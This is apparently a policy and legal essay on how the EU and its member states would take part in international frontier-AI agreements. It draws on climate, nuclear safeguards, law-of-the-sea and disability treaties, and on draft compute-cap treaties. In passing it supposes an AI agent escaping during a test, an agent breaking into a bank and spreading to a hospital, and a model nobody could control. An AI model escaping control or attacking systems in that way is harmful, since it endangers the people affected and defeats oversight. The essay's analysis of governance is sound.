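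Member states could also send their own replies, and at least two did. Austria wrote "on a national basis". Poland raised the possible effect of AI on weapons of mass destruction, one of the main fears about frontier models, and noted that governments had discussed the matter within the EU. The joint reply did not mention it, whether because governments disagreed or because nobody pressed for it, and the point reached the UN only because Poland could write separately.

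EU member states can also sponsor UN resolutions, which the EU cannot do as an observer. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, and Austria sponsored one on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The United States and Russia voted against the military AI resolution. It led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. The 27 member states remain part of the Political Declaration, but the United States, which wrote it, has suspended its work on the text and stopped convening the meetings. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

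In October 2026 the UN announced a new initiative on the military uses of AI (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). The older talks on autonomous weapons take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Those talks ended in November with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The EU's 27 member states gain little from their number of votes there, because any one state can block a decision.

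### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for contact about AI incidents.

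*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different accounts from the two governments. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used the term AI. Neither statement defined an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a commercial agent that escaped during a test or only a military emergency.

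Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 19 November 2026) reported that the US was much less cooperative on global AI rules.

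This arrangement provides very little accountability. The two governments are identifiable, but the published statements only commit them to talking, and neither has to report to anyone. It may still be the most important of these arrangements for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in the two countries and a quick call could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

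The EU appears not to have formally responded to either round. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argued that Europe "is not part of the conversation". In November, Trump's plan to upgrade a US-led AI alliance met resistance in Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

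### Being absent and speaking through the bloc

The EU's structure does not explain its absence from the US-China talks, because Britain and Japan were absent too. The United States and China were each talking to their main competitor.

Europe mostly loses information as a result. Suppose an American agent broke into a Chinese bank and then spread to a hospital in Poland. The US government could warn Beijing through the new channel, but neither statement requires either government to tell Warsaw or Brussels. If the model was on sale in Europe, the developer would have to report the incident to the AI Office, but probably after the US had warned Beijing.

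The EU's absence from the military declarations matters less because its member states take part. If the German army ignored the REAIM principles, other governments would know to ask Germany. But they have no one to ask about the EU's defence spending, or about why five member states on the list of endorsers in Seoul were missing from it in A Coruña.

When member states speak only through the EU, outsiders hear less detail and less disagreement. Poland could raise its point about weapons of mass destruction at the UN because the EU's joint reply did not replace national ones. The EU's uniform positions under the AI convention would not allow this. The UN's practice is better for outsiders, who learn both what the 27 agree on and where they differ. The UN can easily accept both kinds of reply because nobody is interpreting a binding duty in them. Under the convention, contradictory statements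 from the EU and its members could leave other parties unsure what the EU had accepted.

An EU member state can make military commitments without the EU. In 2022, France promised, with the United States and the United Kingdom, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The EU could not have made that promise because it has no nuclear weapons and no say over France's.

France could not offer the United States or China much on commercial frontier models, because the European Commission supervises them. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in general and its military use at the same meeting, and each could speak for his country on both subjects. Europe would have to send the Commission to discuss the models and national governments to discuss military use, and the Council would first have to agree on what the Commission could say.

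## What climate, nuclear, sea and disability treaties show

The European Commission and national governments have divided work under treaties on other subjects for decades. Nobody can yet judge how well the EU complies with an AI treaty, because the AI convention is not in force and the summit declarations created no duties. Treaties on climate, nuclear material, fishing and disability rights are old enough to show what happens when a bloc or one of its members fails to meet its obligations.

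### One climate target for fifteen countries

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Article 4 lets several parties meet their limits jointly if they notify the UN of each one's share in advance. If the group's total emissions stay within the combined limit, every party in the group has complied, regardless of its own emissions.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the European Community and its 15 member states each had to cut emissions by 8% from a base year, usually 1990. They redistributed this target among themselves in what EU Monitor calls a legally binding burden-sharing agreement. According to *Implementing the Kyoto Protocol in the European Community* (2004), Austria agreed to cut its emissions by 13% and Belgium by 7.5%, while Portugal could increase its by 27%.

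Suppose that Germany, Italy and Portugal share a limit of 920 million tonnes. The figures are invented.

| Country | Its share | Emissions if the group meets its limit | Emissions if the group misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 400 | 370 | 415 |
| Italy | 280 | 300 | 300 |
| Portugal | 240 | 235 | 235 |
| Total | 920 | 905 | 950 |

If the EU group meets its joint limit under the Kyoto Protocol, Italy has complied with the protocol despite emitting 20 million tonnes more than its share, so Japan has no grounds for complaint against it. Italy has still broken EU law, because a Council decision of 2002 made the shares binding, and the Commission could take it to court. Greens/EFA's *EU Kyoto targets*, a note from a political group in the European Parliament, listed Italy among seven countries that risked such a case.

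If the group misses its limit, Italy loses that protection. Germany is then responsible for its extra 15 million tonnes and Italy for its extra 20 million, each together with the Community. Portugal kept to its share, so it is not responsible for any of the excess.

The EU met its Kyoto target comfortably, so the clause on joint failure remains untested. In 2014 the European Environment Agency found every European country with a target except Italy on track, according to a summary in Agriculture XPRT's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe*. Countries had until November 2015 to cover any gap with emission credits. The final emissions figure for all EU members with targets was about 19% below the base year, as climatechange.ie's *EU meets Kyoto targets under first commitment period (2008-2012)* reported. Some of that reduction came from the collapse of eastern European industry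 in the 1990s and the 2008 recession.

The protocol's compliance committee acted against individual member states over their reports. In April 2008 it found that Greece's system for estimating emissions was inadequate and barred the country from trading emission units. Greece regained the right in November after improving the system. It could be penalized despite sharing a target with other member states because it was a party in its own right and had to submit its own figures.

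### What Paris changed

The Paris Agreement of 2015 still allows joint targets, but a member that misses its own target is no longer excused when the group meets the joint one. Under Article 4(16), parties that act jointly must notify the UN of the terms of their agreement, including each party's emission level, when they submit their climate plans. Article 4(17) makes each party responsible for its own level. Where a bloc is itself a party, Article 4(18) makes each member state responsible for its level both individually and together with the bloc. Italy and the EU would therefore be responsible for Italy's extra 20 million tonnes even if the group had met its limit.

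Paris is clearer than Kyoto about who is responsible, but the consequences of missing a target are weaker. A party that exceeded its Kyoto limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30% added. Under Paris, parties must pursue measures aimed at their targets but have no strict legal duty to reach them. Experts review each party's progress, but the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Clearer responsibility may not make up for the weaker consequences.

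The Paris Agreement could take effect only once 55 parties that together produced 55% of global emissions had joined. Under Article 21(4), a bloc's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members. When the EU ratified in October 2016, only seven member states had done so, and only their emissions went towards the total. The AI convention, by contrast, counts the EU's own ratification.

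Both climate agreements also require a bloc that joins without any of its members to take on all of the obligations. The AI convention has no such rule, which allowed the EU to make a declaration limiting the convention to the EU's own competence.

### Two inspectorates for the same uranium

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is legally separate from the EU but has the same members, and the European Commission runs it. Since around 1960, its inspectors have checked that companies do not divert nuclear material from its declared use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and required states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom's members worried about the cost of a second inspectorate. Other governments, above all the Soviet Union, objected that if only Euratom did the checks, the Europeans would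 be inspecting themselves.

The compromise was an agreement that the IAEA published in 1973 as INFCIRC/193. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) lists seven states without nuclear weapons, Euratom and the IAEA as parties. Other states without nuclear weapons joined the agreement when they joined the bloc. France and Britain, which had nuclear weapons, made separate agreements that did not cover their military programmes.

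The states accept checks on all their nuclear material. Companies send accounts of this material to Euratom, which inspects the plants and passes the accounts to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements, and can do less checking where Euratom's system works well. The agreement requires both to avoid unnecessary duplication.

Duplication was hard to avoid because the IAEA had to reach its own conclusions, and its inspectors could hardly do that from Euratom's reports alone. They often watched Euratom's inspectors work or measured the same material again. European governments and companies complained that they were paying for the same work twice. The IAEA reasonably replied that countries outside Europe would not trust a conclusion that rested on a European body's word.

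In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they would share instruments, laboratories and training, and one inspector would do a job that had previously taken two. Each organisation kept the right to draw its own conclusions. This let the IAEA cut its inspection work in the EU considerably at a time when it needed staff elsewhere, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

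Euratom can sanction a company by withdrawing its nuclear material or putting it under outside administration. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months after it sent uranium to the United States without declaring it. The IAEA has no power over companies, but it is independent of the bloc and can report a state to the UN Security Council, so foreign governments benefit from having both bodies.

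The IAEA has never reported a Euratom member to the Security Council for diverting material. That is encouraging, but most of these states were American allies with little reason to build a bomb, so the system has not had to deal with a state determined to cheat.

Bloc membership has also delayed agreements. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA wanted wider access to undeclared sites. Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) gave it that access in 13 states. They signed together in 1998, but the protocol took effect only in April 2004, once every government had finished its own procedures. Japan also signed in 1998, and its protocol was in force by the end of 1999.

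### Who is liable for a fishing boat

In 2013 a commission of seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about illegal fishing in their waters. Most of the region's fisheries were already fully exploited or overexploited (Stephens 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). The commission asked, among other things, who is liable when a foreign boat licensed under an international agreement breaks the law while fishing. The tribunal concluded that the EU alone is liable for agreements it makes alone, but this helps outside countries less than it may seem.

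ITLOS (2015) held that the EU is not automatically in breach when a boat from a member state fishes illegally. The EU owes "due diligence", which means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them vigilantly, and it is not liable if it has done so. The tribunal also repeated an earlier ruling that the standard can rise with new scientific knowledge and must be stricter for riskier activities.

The EU is liable even though it does not control the boats directly. When it joined the law of the sea convention in 1998, it declared that registering vessels and imposing criminal penalties remained powers of its member states. A West African government can still hold the EU responsible for Spain's failure to police a Spanish boat, much as Britain could in the Spanish police case.

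For mixed agreements, the most useful rule comes from an annex to the law of the sea convention. A country may ask the EU and its members which of them is responsible for a given matter. If they don't reply within a reasonable time, or if they contradict each other, all those concerned become jointly and severally liable, so the country can claim the full amount from any one of them. This gives the bloc a financial reason to answer promptly and clearly, and the outside country doesn't have to study EU law to find out who is responsible.

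The opinion is advisory and concerns a field of exclusive EU competence. The EU also conceded during the hearings that it alone was liable. A court might hesitate to reach the same result for an AI treaty without such an annex, but the duty of due diligence is common enough in international law that it would probably still apply.

For frontier AI, that duty suits a regulator that supervises private companies. If a model on the European market helped somebody carry out an attack, the attack alone would not make the EU liable. Japan would have to show that the AI Office had ignored warnings, lacked the staff to follow them up or failed to use its powers. The stricter standard for riskier activities would help Japan's argument, but much of the evidence would be in the Commission's confidential files.

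### Disability reviews and the gaps between two parties

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is the first human rights convention that the EU joined. It has applied to the EU since January 2011, according to ENIL's *The European Union under scrutiny. Here is what the United Nations said*, and all the member states are parties too. A committee of independent experts reviews each party's reports in public. The EU reports on its own application of the convention, and member states report separately on matters within their competence, according to the European Commission's *The EU and Member States parties of the UNCRPD*.

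The CRPD Committee reviewed the EU in 2015 and again in March 2025. Its *Concluding observations on the combined second and third periodic reports* (2025) show how a bloc and its member states can each hold the other responsible for the same problem. Some member states keep disabled people in residential institutions, which the committee considers a breach of their right to live independently. The EU has helped pay to build and maintain these institutions, and the committee found that the EU's systems for monitoring the money don't effectively ensure compliance with the convention. The EU can reply that national authorities choose the projects, while a national government can reply that the EU approved the funding.

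Another example is involuntary detention in psychiatric facilities, which depends mainly on national law. The committee still criticised the EU's "lack of action" within its competence and called on it to work towards abolishing the practice. It also wanted the EU to use infringement procedures against member states that misuse EU funds.

In 2015 the committee recommended that the EU update its declaration of competence. The EU prepared an overview of the relevant laws in 2017 but never formally updated the declaration, so ten years after the recommendation the experts were still relying on an outdated account of who was responsible for what.

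The 2025 delegation came from the Commission and the EU's mission in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2025). They could explain EU funding rules but could hardly answer for a ministry that ran an institution. The committee can question a member state about such institutions only during that state's own review, which may be years earlier or later.

An optional protocol allows individuals to complain to the committee and lets the committee open inquiries. Many EU member states have ratified it, but the EU has not. In 2020 the committee published an inquiry into Hungary that found grave and systematic violations and criticized, among other things, the use of EU money for institutions. The committee could not investigate the EU for supplying that money.

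The Hungarian inquiry was possible only because the member states are parties too. Outsiders also learn far more from the reviews than they would from a single EU report. But the committee cannot impose penalties, and some of its 2025 recommendations repeat those of 2015. A similar gap could arise with frontier AI, because the EU helps to pay for supercomputers that member states host. If a national agency trained a dangerous model on one of them, the EU could describe the funding and the member state could describe the project in reports written years apart.

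### The 2011 articles and joint responsibility

The International Law Commission drafted general rules for such cases in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only taken note of them, but lawyers use them as the starting point.

Under the articles, an organisation is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. As under the 1986 Vienna Convention, it cannot use its internal rules to excuse a breach. The conduct of its own officials is attributable to it, but the conduct of officials lent by a state is attributable only if the organisation has effective control over what they do.

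This fits the EU badly, because national authorities carry out most EU law and the Commission does not direct their daily work. If Spanish police misused an AI system, the conduct would look like Spain's, but the duty under the AI convention would be the EU's, so a lawyer for the EU could argue that nobody had committed a wrongful act. The better reply, and the approach taken in the fishing opinion, is that the EU breached its own duty by failing to ensure that Spain complied.

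The European Commission wanted the International Law Commission to treat national authorities as acting for the EU when they implement EU law. The drafters did not include such a rule, although Article 64 allows for special rules. Rulings have differed. In 2005 a World Trade Organization panel accepted, in a dispute over protected food names, that national authorities acted in effect as organs of the Community. The same year, in the *Bosphorus* case, the European Court of Human Rights held Ireland responsible for impounding a Yugoslav-owned aircraft, even though an EU regulation had left it no choice. The Court found no violation because it considered that EU law protected rights well enough.

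Under Article 62, a member state is responsible for what its organisation does only if the state has accepted that responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it. Even then, the state's responsibility is presumed to be subsidiary, so the injured party must turn to the organisation first. Article 61 covers a state that uses an organisation to evade one of its own obligations, but EU members have no obligations of their own to evade under the AI convention.

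If the EU and its members are all responsible for the same act, Article 48 lets an injured party pursue any of them, though it cannot recover more than its loss. Lawyers have long disputed when this applies to mixed agreements. In 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Community and its members were jointly liable for every obligation in an aid treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, unless the treaty provided otherwise. Supporters say outsiders should not suffer because Europeans divide their powers in a complicated way. Critics say responsibility should depend on who has competence, because otherwise Luxembourg could be liable for a failure it had no power to prevent.

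Joint responsibility is the better default for frontier AI, since a government dealing with a dangerous model has no time for a dispute about EU powers. The objection about Luxembourg is fair, but the law of the sea annex largely resolves it, because Luxembourg escapes liability if it and the EU promptly and consistently say who is responsible.

### Draft AI treaties written for states

The leading draft treaties on frontier AI do not provide for blocs as parties. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, and its opening article follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

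The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations. For runs above 10^22, a party would have to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, reach the lower threshold in about a week. Parties would have to move any cluster larger than that to a declared site within 120 days and update their register of chips every 90 days.

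The draft's ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so it would prohibit training any new model large enough to trigger that presumption.

The draft's parties are "States", and its Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, gives each party one vote and reserves five of 15 council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. France would have a guaranteed seat, and the other 26 EU members would compete for elected ones. The shorter *International treaty for global compute caps* also imposes its duties on "each State Party".

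A treaty open only to states would cause trouble in Europe. The EU could not join it, and its member states probably could not accept limits on commercial models by themselves, because the AI Act already covers those models. The EU would have to authorise them to join on its behalf, as it has done with older conventions. The Council would have to agree, and a few reluctant governments could delay the decision. The simplest solution is to add a clause admitting regional organisations.

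Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal would suit the EU best. It calls for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes that proposal as the closest to its own plan for an inspection agency. The EU already has one market and one regulator for these models, so it could hold one certificate. But withdrawing the certificate would punish all 27 countries for a failure in one, so inspectors might be reluctant to do it.

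None of these treaties is close to adoption. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2026), who published a later version of the MIRI draft, write that the political will does not yet exist.

### Clauses that would work for frontier AI

Euratom's system of accounts and inspections is the best model for limits on computing power. The IAEA checks whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Inspectors could do something similar with chips by counting those at declared sites and looking for undeclared sites through sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

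One chip register for the whole EU would work better than 27 national ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares developers who might split a training run among several providers with people who split bank transfers to avoid reporting limits. A developer could divide a run among Finland, Spain and Poland, keeping each part below the threshold, and only someone with all three countries' records would notice the total. The EU would need new legislation to create the register, because the AI Office supervises models and has no general inventory of chips.

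An outside inspectorate would still have to take its own measurements, as the IAEA does. Sharing equipment but drawing separate conclusions, as under the New Partnership Approach, could limit the cost. The MIRI draft leaves approval to American and Chinese inspectors. European governments would probably refuse this, because Europe would be inspected without having its own inspectors at the American and Chinese sites.

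INFCIRC/193 is also a good model for who should be party to an AI treaty. The parties could be the EU, its member states and an inspection agency, with the EU responsible for commercial developers and each government for its own military and intelligence computing. States should not have to wait for the slowest government to ratify, as they did with the Additional Protocol, so the treaty could take effect for each state as it ratified.

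A frontier AI treaty should also say what happens when a country leaves the bloc. When Britain left Euratom, it had to negotiate new agreements with the IAEA, which were signed in 2018 and took over at the end of 2020. An AI treaty could keep the old duties in force until new ones replaced them.

Governments have reused the usual clause on bloc votes many times, so it would be easy to copy into an AI agreement. A paper from the European Union and its members (2025) quotes versions from the disability convention and the Minamata Convention on mercury. Negotiators still argue about whether a bloc's vote should count members who are absent. In 2024 talks on a pandemic agreement, the EU's negotiators threatened to walk out if only parties present at the meeting could be counted, according to KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024).

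An AI agreement that used the law of the sea rule on information would need a shorter deadline. A "reasonable time" to say who is responsible for a fishing boat could be months. The MIRI draft gives a party five days to respond to a concern about its activities. The EU and its members could have the same deadline to say who is responsible, and would become jointly liable if they missed it.

### Clauses that would not

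Under the Kyoto Protocol, a member that misses its target is excused if the group meets its combined target. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so Germany's extra cuts make up for Italy's excess. Dangerous training runs cannot be offset in this way. If one EU member state allowed a banned run, the restraint of the other 26 would not make the resulting model any safer. A group could sensibly share a limit on its total number of chips, but a limit on each training run has to bind every country separately, much as Article 4(18) of the Paris Agreement makes each member state responsible for its own emission level.

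Due diligence alone would be too weak a standard for a ban. It is a fair standard for reporting or supervision, where a diligent regulator can correct its mistakes. But if a banned training run produced a system that nobody could control, the EU's diligence would not undo the harm. The MIRI draft therefore requires each party to prohibit and prevent such work, and lets other parties take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. That clause would be especially hard to accept for sites in the EU, because member states have promised to defend one another.

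An exemption like the nuclear one for France and Britain would also do more harm in an AI treaty. Weapons-grade uranium is a distinct material that a government can keep in separate plants, but the same chips can train a commercial model and a military one on the same day. A country with a military exemption could therefore move a forbidden training run to a military site.

Inspectors also lack a test for what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but AI capabilities can't be counted or detected in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that inspectors can still monitor large training runs much as they monitor enrichment. Counting the operations in a training run is feasible, but a fixed limit on them grows weaker as algorithms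 improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model.

The MIRI draft lets its technical body change thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, when delay would be dangerous. The EU would struggle with such a rule because the Council normally has to agree on a position before a treaty body makes a decision with legal effects. The EU could solve this by giving the Commission standing authority to accept stricter temporary limits, if member states were willing to give up their say for 30 days.
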